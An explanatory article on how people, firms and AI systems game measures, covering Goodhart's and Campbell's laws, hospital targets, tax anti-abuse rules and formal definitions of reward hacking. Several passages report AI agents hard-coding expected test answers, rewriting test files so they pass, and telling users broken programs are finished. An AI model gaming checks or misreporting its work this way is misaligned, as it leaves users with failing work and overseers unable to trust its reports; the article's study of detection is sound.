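# Gaming of measures and fixed rules: how people, firms and AI systems satisfy them in form, and how to detect it

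## What it means to game a measure

To game a measure is to satisfy it in a way that defeats or bypasses its purpose. Economists, psychologists, anthropologists and computer scientists have described the problem, mostly without reading one another's work. Their examples include hospital waiting times, school tests, central banking and the training of AI systems.

A rule-maker wants to achieve something, the purpose, but cannot observe it directly, or doing so in every case would take too much effort. The rule-maker therefore judges an actor by a measure, an observable quantity that usually tracks how well the purpose is met. The actor may be a hospital, a firm, a teacher, an AI developer or an AI system in training. Often the rule-maker also sets a trigger, a value of the measure at which a duty, penalty or reward begins. The measure rarely covers the whole purpose, and an actor can sometimes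 do well on it by exploiting what it leaves out.

### Two running examples

England has a target that patients who come to a hospital emergency department should be sent home, admitted to a ward or transferred elsewhere within four hours. The purpose is prompt care for people who may be seriously ill. The measure is the time between arrival and departure, and the trigger is four hours. A patient who leaves after three hours and fifty-nine minutes counts as a success and one who leaves two minutes later as a failure, though their care may have been the same. A hospital can meet the target honestly by putting more doctors on busy shifts, speeding up blood tests or freeing ward beds sooner. It can also game the target by delaying the start of the clock. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, a piece from the Independent Social Research Foundation that draws on research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher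 Hood, describes patients waiting in queues of ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them within four hours of letting them in, so the recorded times left out part of the wait.

The other example is an AI coding agent, which writes and runs programs on its own to complete a task. Its developer wants programs that work. Nobody can read every program, so the developer uses automatic tests that compare a program's output on chosen inputs with the right answers, and rewards the agent when all the tests pass. Suppose the task is to compute the number of days between two dates, and the tests try twenty pairs of dates. A correct solution accounts for month lengths and leap years. A gamed solution contains a list of the twenty pairs with their answers and fails on other pairs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists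 such hard-coding among the ways current agents often cheat, along with exploiting the tests themselves. AI researchers call the measure here a proxy reward and the gaming reward hacking or specification gaming.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem began as a joke about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist, joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank soon asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates, was predictable. The results, which the Bank published in 1970, suggested that the relationship was quite stable. If demand responded reliably to interest rates, officials could control money growth by changing those rates and drop the direct limits on bank lending that had been in force almost continuously since 1939. The Bank used this as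 one argument for the new policy, which came in 1971. By 1973 the relationship had broken down, as broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, had grown far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

In *Whither Now?* (1997), a memoir of his career, Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the change of policy itself. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such good rates on large ones that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead. Goodhart was struck that between 1972 and 1974 equations of this kind failed in most of the developed world, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the kind of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred,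 held up well.

He turned this into what he calls a jocular footnote for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. In the usual wording, repeated in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The memoir's version refers to a government relying on the regularity and omits "tend to". There is some independent support for the pattern, though the finding is milder than collapse. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Australian central bank, cites a comparison of several developed economies in which the targeted kind of money related to the rest of the economy differently from the untargeted kinds.

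Goodhart's claim was about a statistical relationship, which could break down without anyone cheating, because banks and borrowers responded sensibly to new rules. His law resembles the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people adjust to the change. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post written in the first person as Goodhart, distinguishes the two by arguing that authorities who set a target also want to show that they have met it. They may therefore change their own conduct, or ignore manipulation they notice among the people they regulate. If that is right, the rule-maker cannot always be trusted to report gaming.

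The American psychologist Donald Campbell encountered the problem while working on the evaluation of government programmes. His law, from a 1976 paper reprinted as Campbell (2011), holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. This adds to Goodhart's law that the damage grows as people rely more on the measure, and that the work being measured gets worse as well as the number becoming less reliable.

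For the first point, Campbell compares votes with the census. The census had few safeguards, and people could easily have evaded them, yet the public in his region trusted it and suspected the vote counts. He explains that jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census. For the second, he turns to police departments that officials judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some police distorted this figure by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. The practice also corrupted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by admitting to other unsolved burglaries, including, in the view of the researcher who studied this, many he had not committed.

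Another of Campbell's cases resembles that of the coding agent. In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would appear on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous. Campbell thought that such tests might well be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost their value once the score became the goal of the teaching.

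Cases like these show that the corruption happens and how, but not how fast it grows with use, because Campbell collected cases where something had gone wrong. He also names indicators that seemed relatively immune, including the American cost-of-living index, so his law is better read as describing a pressure that some indicators withstand.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’*, her paper about the spread of audit through British universities. She was passing on a formulation by Keith Hoskin, who had published a chapter on the history of accountability the year before. One of her examples is the class of a university degree. The more everyone expects an upper second, the less anyone can learn about a student from it. Again,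 this can happen without anyone cheating. Her wider complaint about audit, that it has "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits", is closer to Campbell's point than to Goodhart's.

Strathern's sentence is easy to remember but, taken literally, too strong. It omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's differences of degree, so it implies that a measure is sound until it becomes a target and useless afterwards. Most real measures are somewhere in between. A hospital's four-hour figures could mislead about the patients who left just before the deadline and still show correctly that one department is much slower than another. Campbell's version is probably the most useful of the three for someone setting a measure, because it ties the damage to how much depends on the number, and the rule-maker can change that.

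Hennessy and Goodhart later turned the idea into a mathematical model. A statistician fits a formula to past data that no one has manipulated, giving some characteristic of a person a weight β, and publishes the formula. People then inflate that characteristic by an amount *a* to get a better prediction, such as a higher credit score. In the simplest case, the inflation costs them *ca*²/2, where *c* is larger the harder the characteristic is to fake. Inflating adds β*a* to the prediction, so their best choice is *a* = β/*c*. This makes the prediction too high by β²/*c*, an error that quadruples when the weight doubles.

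A statistician who knows *c* can make the predictions accurate again by subtracting β²/*c* from each one. People still game the measure, because anyone who stopped would take the deduction without having had the gain. Everyone therefore continues to bear the cost of manipulation but no longer benefits from it. The correction depends on everyone facing the same known cost. Hennessy and Goodhart point to related work in which people differ and the error cannot be removed entirely.

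### How a training signal works

People inflate a credit score because they want the loan. For an AI system in training, reinforcement learning takes the place of such incentives. Developers score the system's attempts and make higher-scoring behavior more likely.

For a language model, the procedure is roughly as follows. The model writes text in small pieces, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training software picks each piece at random according to those probabilities, so repeating a task produces many different attempts. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The changed model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. Researchers call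 the resulting rule for choosing actions, here the next piece of text, the policy.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the earlier task with the dates. Five fail and score 0. Two solve the problem properly and score 1. One contains the list of expected answers and also scores 1. A common training method compares each score with the batch average, here 3/8, so it reinforces each of the three passing attempts in proportion to 5/8 and discourages each failure in proportion to 3/8. It reinforces the list of answers as much as each of the two proper solutions, because the algorithm uses only the score to tell good attempts from bad. If the task were so hard that no proper solution passed, the list would be the only attempt that training reinforced.

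The score can come from hand-written rules, such as the points in a game, or from automatic tests, as with the coding agent. For qualities that are hard to test, such as whether an answer is helpful, developers often use a reward model. They ask people to rate or compare a sample of outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions to score far more outputs than people could read. The score can then be wrong in two ways: the model can mispredict what people would approve of, and people can approve of a bad answer.

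A reward model can also pick up preferences that nobody intended. Rogero recounts OpenAI's April 2026 explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures than to similar outputs that didn't. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and their outputs were used to train further models, which strengthened the habit.

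The standard historical example is simpler. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's own points as the score. The developers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle through the same three targets repeatedly without finishing. Learning to do this doesn't require a plan. Early in training an agent steers more or less at random, and some of its attempts happen to hit the targets more than once. Those attempts score higher, so training makes similar ones more common. The agent was primitive by today's standards, but a far larger model can learn to hard-code an answer in the same way.

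### Whether the actor knows

The manager who keeps ambulances waiting outside knows that the wait defeats the purpose of the four-hour target. Most people who game a measure can likewise tell the number from the thing it stands for, even if they have excuses, as the Texarkana contractors did. The boat agent could not make this distinction, because it had the picture on the screen and the points but no information about what a race is. The same problem can arise without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a study of models trained on labelled chest scans to recognise pneumonia. The models had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

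So a trained system may game a measure because doing so scored well in training, even if it doesn't represent the measure's purpose. Current language models often may represent it, since their training text includes a great deal about what tests are for. Many also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Rogero describes many of the cases from 2026 as looking deliberate and premeditated, and quotes a finding from one benchmark that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The remaining episodes also passed the tests, but without an explicit rationale.

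The difference affects what a rule-maker can do. A health ministry can explain the purpose of its target to a manager, appeal to professional duty, and threaten dismissal. A developer can also explain the purpose to a language model, but if training keeps rewarding the list of answers, each time the model games the measure undetected, it becomes more likely to do so again, whatever its instructions were.

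## Deciding whether a result counts as gaming

When a score improves, whoever relies on it has to judge whether the actor earned the improvement. Four steps settle most cases:

1. State the purpose in words that don't mention the measure.
2. State the measure exactly, including when its clock starts or which inputs it covers.
3. Choose a baseline of ordinary conduct, meaning what a competent actor with the same resources would do without any special interest in the score.
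4. Ask whether the result scores better than the baseline while serving the purpose worse.

Suppose 80% of an emergency department's patients leave within four hours of coming through the door, and a typical patient leaves three and a half hours after their ambulance arrives. A year later the department reports 95%, but the typical time from ambulance arrival to leaving has risen to four hours because ambulances now queue outside. The department has gamed the target, because its score has improved while patients wait longer. If that time had fallen to three hours, the higher score would not have been gaming, even if the managers cared only about the number.

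The purpose has to be stated first because an actor can otherwise supply a convenient one afterwards, as the Texarkana contractors did. If the purpose of a test is only to get a higher score, no way of raising the score counts as gaming.

### When two rewards are hackable

Computer scientists have tried to make the comparison exact. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, which are rules for giving points to what an agent does. One represents the purpose (the true reward) and the other is the proxy. Write J₁(π) for the total that a policy π can expect under one of them and J₂(π) for its total under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

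J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and the true objective form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the total for one and lowers the total for the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and an agent can increase the proxy total as much as possible without lowering the true one.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The owner might instead reward only the attic and bedroom, [1, 1, 0], or only the attic, [1, 0, 0].

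| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. The two-room proxy, which counts the attic and bedroom, is safe, at least if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To raise that score, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can give up is the kitchen, which is worth the same as one of them, so the true reward can't fall.

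Whether it is safe to ignore differences in value also depends on the numbers. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving one point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same scoring is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score more than the kitchen (2 points to 1) but are worth less (2.5 to 3).

This kind of safety disappears once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time, its expected reward is 0.9 under the two-room proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. The robot has given up cleaning the kitchen to raise its chance of cleaning the attic by a tenth, which it couldn't do when it had to either always or never clean each room.

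The general result works in the same way. A policy's expected total is the sum, over every situation and action, of the points for that action multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take it there (its visit count, with later visits usually counting for less). The total is therefore linear in the visit counts, and two reward functions are two sets of weights on the same counts. Unless both rewards put every policy in the same order, or one of them gives every policy the same total, some small trade between counts raises one total and lowers the other. Random policies make every such trade available. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only in those two cases. The same is true over just the policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. With a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight choices of rooms,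 useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The strength of this definition is that its guarantee holds however an agent searches, so an unhackable proxy stays safe even if a strange new behavior suddenly appears in training. But almost no realistic measure is unhackable, and a measure can be hackable without anyone having hacked it. The definition also counts cases where the proxy score falls while the true goal is better served. A robot learning to wash dishes could in theory do badly at dishes and solve climate change, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and that possibility makes the proxy hackable although no one need worry about it. Trivial disagreements between proxy and goal also count as much as disastrous ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring differences below some size ε, or weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to reach it. As it stands, the definition is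 more useful for assessing a measure in advance than for judging a result.

### When a result is worse than ordinary conduct

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with how designers choose proxies. A designer pictures ordinary behavior and picks something that usually accompanies the purpose under that behavior. They call this ordinary behavior the base policy. A proxy qualifies as reasonable if it has a positive correlation with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy does:

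J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where R is the true reward.

One of their tests is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The goal is short commutes, the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under a standard model of human driving. Cars trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic move freely but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward was minus the total commute time, in thousands. The base policy scored −2.28, the speed-trained policy −57.38, and a policy trained directly on commute time −0.93. Training on a proxy also lowered the true reward below the base policy's in their simulations of pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, in a language model trained on a reward model, and in a small grid world where a robot could stand in a sprinkler so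 that all its tomatoes appeared watered.

This definition comes much closer to what people mean by gaming. The correlation requirement excludes cases where a developer trains an agent on the exact opposite of the purpose, since bad results would then be expected. A merely mediocre result doesn't count as hacking either. Laidlaw and colleagues also use this set-up to derive a lower bound on how much the true reward improves.

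The weak point is the base policy. If a hospital's previous care was dreadful, it could hold ambulances outside and still do no worse than before. Or it might hire more doctors while also holding ambulances, so that patients are better off overall but part of the recorded improvement is false. Similarly, if a coding agent's base policy can't solve a task, an honest attempt and a list of memorised answers both leave a broken program. If we count only working programs, the list is no worse than the baseline, even though it makes a visible failure look like a success.

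One alternative is to compare the result with what the best possible conduct would achieve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximises it achieves less true reward than the best policy could. This definition helps someone who wants to repair a measure, but under it any measure counts as misspecified if pursuing it gives less than the best possible result, and nobody knows what that result would be for an emergency department.

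Ordinary conduct is a better comparison for judging results, provided the fourth step is amended in two ways. The first is to judge each practice separately, so that hiring new doctors doesn't excuse the ambulance queue. The second is to also count a rise in the score as gaming when the practice that caused it serves the purpose no better, because that practice has bypassed the purpose.

### Tampering, honest error and fraud

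Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the score, as when a coding agent rewrites the test file so that every program passes. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects it can observe. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Adding test cases would defeat an agent that has memorised the answers, but an agent that can edit the tests can edit the new ones too, so the developer has to take away its access.

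An honest error can produce the same score as gaming. Suppose a programmer thinks every fourth year is a leap year and writes a date program that goes wrong across February 1900. If none of the twenty tests covers that month, the faulty program passes. One can tell the two apart by asking whether the actor would have done the same under a slightly different measure. The programmer would have made the same mistake whichever dates the tests used, but the list of memorised answers would have changed with the tests.

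Rule-makers make honest errors as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace many cases of reward hacking to designers who misjudged how small rewards would add up, as in the boat race, or which actions would earn the most reward. Such an error explains why gaming was possible, but the result still counts as gaming.

Fraud involves a false statement of fact. A hospital that keeps ambulances waiting can still report its door-to-departure times truthfully, but one that invents the times commits fraud. *Upper Tribunal dismisses Appeal in landmark labour market tax fraud case*, by the barristers' chambers 6 Pump Court, describes companies that pretended to be separate and independently run, each with its own director in the Philippines, to claim reliefs meant for small British firms. Fraudsters in fact controlled them all centrally. If a group really had split itself into independent firms, it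 would have made no false statement, and the question would be whether the rules allowed it to benefit.

### Permitted planning in tax law

A deliberate response to a rule is not always gaming. Tax courts have repeatedly had to make this distinction, and two famous decisions from 1935 reached opposite conclusions.

To reduce his tax, the Duke of Westminster signed deeds from 1930 promising weekly sums to people who already worked for him. According to Lord Atkin in the House of Lords case *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935), they kept working, and the Duke paid them only enough on top to match their old wages. The tax authority argued that the promised sums were in substance still wages, but the court relied on the deeds to decide what the payments were, and the Duke won. Lord Tomlin said that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax.

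In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat a series of transactions as a tax-reducing "reorganization", even though they followed the statutory wording, because they had no business purpose. A woman's company held 1,000 shares in another company. It moved them into a new company, which issued all its own stock to her. Within days the new company dissolved, having done no other business, and handed her the 1,000 shares, which she sold at a profit. The court didn't question anyone's right to reduce taxes by means the law permits. The Second Circuit had already explained the reasoning when it heard the case as *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934): Congress did not necessarily mean to cover a transaction just because it fitted the dictionary definition of every term in the statute.

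Britain has since limited the Duke's freedom by statute. The general anti-abuse rule in the *Finance Act 2013* applies where it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement, and where the arrangement is also abusive. Abusive means that one "cannot reasonably" regard it as a reasonable course of action in relation to the tax rules concerned. A court must consider all the circumstances, including:

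- whether the results fit the principles and policy objectives of those rules;
- whether the taxpayer used contrived or abnormal steps;
- whether the arrangement was intended to exploit shortcomings in the rules.

The tax authority, HMRC (2020), calls this a double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme is unreasonable must still find that this rule doesn't apply to it if someone else could reasonably think the scheme is reasonable. HMRC adds that, for this purpose, it is not reasonable to hold that drafting errors are for Parliament to deal with and taxpayers may exploit them freely.

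HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2018) gives examples of both acceptable and abusive tax planning. A hairdresser may weigh the tax consequences when deciding whether to trade alone or through a company, because the law plainly offers both choices. Two unconnected companies may not use complex transactions to transfer losses between them when specific rules exist to stop this. Contrivance alone doesn't make an arrangement abusive, since a taxpayer may take odd-looking steps to avoid being taxed on more than the real economic gain.

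The rule also includes a method for choosing a baseline. To cancel an abusive tax advantage, HMRC must often work out which transaction would have achieved the same commercial aim without the abuse. It chooses the most likely one, even if another would have been taxed more. It doesn't ask what this particular taxpayer would have done, because someone who wanted only the tax saving might have done nothing. Someone judging a hospital or a coding agent can likewise ask how a typical actor would pursue the legitimate aim.

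It makes sense to check first whether the actor has satisfied the measure at all. Taxation's *Taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal* (2024) describes a scheme in which company directors received gold bullion, sold it immediately and used the proceeds to build up credits they could later draw on. An independent advisory panel called the scheme "abnormal and contrived", but Tax Journal reports that the tribunal found it failed under ordinary tax law, so the tribunal never had to apply the anti-abuse rule.

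### Three hard cases

**Teaching to the test.** The purpose is for pupils to learn a subject, the measure is their test score, and the baseline is ordinary teaching for the same number of hours. A teacher who covers the syllabus from which the examiners draw their questions isn't gaming, even if the test determines every lesson. Drilling pupils in the actual questions is gaming, because their scores rise while they learn less of everything else. It is harder to judge a teacher who drops the topics that never come up. Pupils may then know the remaining topics better, and whether they have lost out depends on how much the dropped topics matter to the purpose. If the purpose is fluent reading and the teacher has dropped science, a reading score can be genuine while the school as a whole does worse. In that case the reading test still measures reading, but whoever judges the school by reading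 alone has chosen too narrow a measure.

**A firm that stays below a size limit.** Suppose a safety duty begins at 50 employees, and a firm that would otherwise have grown to 55 stays at 49. If the limit exists to spare small firms a cost they can't easily bear, this firm is the kind that lawmakers meant to exempt. It has used no contrived step, since choosing how many people to employ is an ordinary business decision. Its response is better described as avoidance than gaming, though it means six fewer jobs. If the firm instead puts its next six workers in a second company under the same managers, it is gaming the limit, because the business is as large as it would have been and the workers have lost the protection. If the owners also claim that someone else runs the second company, they commit fraud. A cluster of firms at 49 employees could include all three kinds.

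A user gives a coding agent a failing program and tells it only to make the tests pass, and the agent writes the expected answers into the code. This counts as gaming because people normally use that instruction to mean "fix the program", and a typical programmer would understand it that way. The result is also worse for the user than an honest report of failure, which would at least have shown that the problem remained. The user deserves some of the blame for the wording, since the agent did follow the literal instruction. If the user only wanted placeholder output for a demonstration, passing the tests was the whole purpose and the agent didn't game them. Researchers can design tasks that remove this ambiguity. ImpossibleBench, for example, is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions.

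### Whether intention matters

One view is that a result can count as gaming whether or not anyone intended it. Neither of the formal definitions includes intention, and patients in the ambulance queue wait just as long whether a manager planned the queue or fell into the habit. The boat agent's points were useless as a guide to how well it raced, whatever it understood. Intention is also hard to prove. HMRC, the British tax authority, decides objectively whether a tax advantage was a main purpose, without requiring anyone to establish what the taxpayer was thinking, although it expects the objective purpose and the taxpayer's actual purpose to differ very rarely. The Upper Tribunal went further in *Elphysic Limited v The Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2025), a case about VAT, the British sales tax. It held that HMRC could cancel a company's VAT registration because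 of fraud without showing that the company's directors knew, or should have known, about the fraud.

The other answer is that people are right to distinguish exploiting a rule from merely benefiting from it. The anti-abuse rule lists an intention to exploit shortcomings among the relevant circumstances. RPC's *Upper Tribunal allows taxpayers' appeals in EIS case* (2025) reports that, in a dispute over a tax relief for investors, the tribunal sided with two entrepreneurs because a tax advantage wasn't their main purpose, even if it was the effect. Intention also helps to predict what someone will do next. A manager who deliberately found one gap will probably look for another when the rule-maker closes it, while one who drifted into a bad practice may stop when told.

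These answers suit different decisions. A developer can decide whether to believe a score by looking at the result and the baseline, and so can reject the memorised list of dates without settling whether the agent meant to cheat. What the actor understood matters more when deciding whether to punish it or trust it with other work. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the list would fail on other dates and then told the user the program was finished, the developer has a reason to doubt its reports on tasks that have no tests.

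## Finding where a measure can part from its purpose

The baseline test needs results, which someone still designing a measure doesn't have yet. The designer can instead look for ways a high score could arise without serving the purpose. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The four often occur together, but each calls for a different check.

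### Noise, extremes, causes and adversaries

The regressional mechanism comes from noise. A score is partly true quality and partly luck, so anyone who selects high scorers also selects for luck. In the simplest model, M = G + N, where M is the measure, G is the goal and N is normally distributed noise. Suppose that quality and noise are independent, and that both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected quality of someone who scores *m* is then

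E[G | M = *m*] = *m* × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)) = *m*/2.

Someone who scores 3 has an expected true quality of 1.5. Quality and noise have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of an unusual score. If the noise had a third of the variance of quality, the expected quality would be 2.25.

Suppose a health ministry picks the ten hospitals with the best scores in one year as examples for others to follow. Their scores will probably be lower the next year, even if none of them cheated or reduced its effort. Similarly, an AI developer may have a model write a hundred answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. That answer is probably good, but not as good as its score suggests.

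This mechanism is usually mild, because the top scorer is still the best guess. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as the easiest of the four to overcome, since one can shrink each estimate as above. How well that works depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are much more common than very large merits, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, if an exam clerk occasionally types an extra zero, the highest marks are a poor guide to who knows the subject.

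In the extremal mechanism, a measure is pushed beyond the range in which anyone has observed how it relates to the goal. The rule-maker may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line to a curve that looks straight in the ordinary range. Or the relationship may change past some point, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument was built to record. Suppose a ministry finds that, among hospitals with 70% to 85% of their beds full, the fuller ones treat patients just as well at lower cost. If it then sets a target of 99%, hospitals may have no bed for the next emergency.

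A reward model has the same weakness, because it learns from people's ratings of fairly ordinary answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare among the rated answers, where the scores become unreliable. Data from the ordinary range can show how noisy a measure is, but they may not reveal a sudden change outside that range.

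The causal mechanism arises when a rule-maker relies on a correlation to intervene and the intervention changes that correlation. Suppose an education ministry makes schools teach test technique, such as how to eliminate wrong options. Scores rise, but they now depend partly on the new lessons, so they are a weaker guide to what pupils know. For AI training, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers happen to be long. Training against a reward model that has learned to use length as a clue will then produce longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant add that this can happen even to a rule-maker who understood the original relationship perfectly. For example, planners who put enough windmills in one place will slow the wind they had measured.

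In the adversarial mechanism, an actor whose goals differ from the rule-maker's causes the breakdown, often by exploiting one of the other three mechanisms. Sometimes the reward itself creates the motive, as in the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a documented case in a footnote. To improve her own performance rating, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to questions on statewide tests of basic skills, and was caught in 1989. The AI counterpart is a coding agent that rewrites the tests so that they always pass. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says its experiments were unlikely to capture this mechanism, because its models were too weak to manipulate their scores. By 2026, Wang and colleagues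 had a category for exploits that alter tests, logs or other parts of the environment.

### Which of the four involve gaming

Regressional and extremal failures need only selection. The ten hospitals would have disappointed the ministry even if they had not known about the ranking. A causal failure needs an intervention, but the rule-maker can make it alone. Only the adversarial mechanism requires an actor who responds to the measure, so only it has to involve gaming. The same act can be a mistake or an exploit, depending on who does it. A ministry that orders lessons in test technique has misjudged cause and effect, while a teacher who adds them to protect her rating is exploiting the measure.

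A rule-maker who ignores the difference will accuse honest people. When last year's best hospitals do worse this year, the formula above gives the drop to expect from noise alone, and only a much larger drop needs investigating.

In AI training the distinction is less clear, because the developer is selecting the system's behavior. Even with no adversary at the start of training, selection alone can produce a policy that games the measure by reliably earning points for worthless work, as it did with the racing boat.

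### Dividing effort between two tasks

An actor can also respond to a measure in a damaging way without any dishonesty. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a teacher who divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. She spends t₁ on the first and t₂ on the second, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). Her pay rises by α for each unit of measured effort, give or take some noise. If she does some of both, her best choice satisfies

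α = C₁ and 0 = C₂,

where C₁ is what one more unit of effort on basic skills would cost her, and C₂ is the same for thinking. She adds effort to each task until the next unit costs her as much as it earns. For thinking it earns nothing, but she still does some, because the model allows people to enjoy work up to a point.

The effect of raising α depends on how the tasks interact. If they compete for her time and energy, more work on basic skills makes each hour on thinking harder for her, so she does less of it. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task increases her work on both.

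For a small example in which the two kinds of work compete, let C₁ = t₁ + t₂/2 − 15 and C₂ = t₂ + t₁/2 − 15, where t₁ and t₂ are her weekly hours of tested and untested work. Solving the two conditions gives t₁ = 10 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 10 − 2α/3, so for every two hours she adds to the tested work, she takes one from the untested work. Suppose an hour of tested work is worth 4 to her pupils, and an hour of untested work is worth either 2 or 10.

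| Reward α | Tested hours | Untested hours | Total value if an untested hour is worth 2 | Total value if it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 140 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 72 | 136 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 84 | 132 |

In the last column, the reward makes her work four hours longer and leaves her pupils worse off.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, ignoring noise in the test, the best reward α is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of an hour on the tested and untested tasks, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how strongly the tasks compete, here ½. If a tested hour is worth 4 and an untested hour 2, the best α is 4 − 1 = 3. A reward of 6 would help the pupils more, but the added benefit would be smaller than the burden of the extra work on the teacher. If an untested hour is worth 10 instead, the formula gives −1, a penalty for good test results. Teachers could easily avoid the penalty by lowering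 the scores, so the practical choice is a fixed salary. If the teacher dislikes risk, noise in the test is another reason for a weak reward.

In the extreme case, she finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. The two conditions then can't both hold for any positive α, and even a small reward makes her drop the untested task entirely. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure lateness but not care or courtesy. They admit another plausible explanation is that owners often change the design halfway through, which would void the bonus.

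Fast-food chains are better evidence because their restaurants are so alike. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profits. This fits the model, since a franchisee also owns the business's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it.

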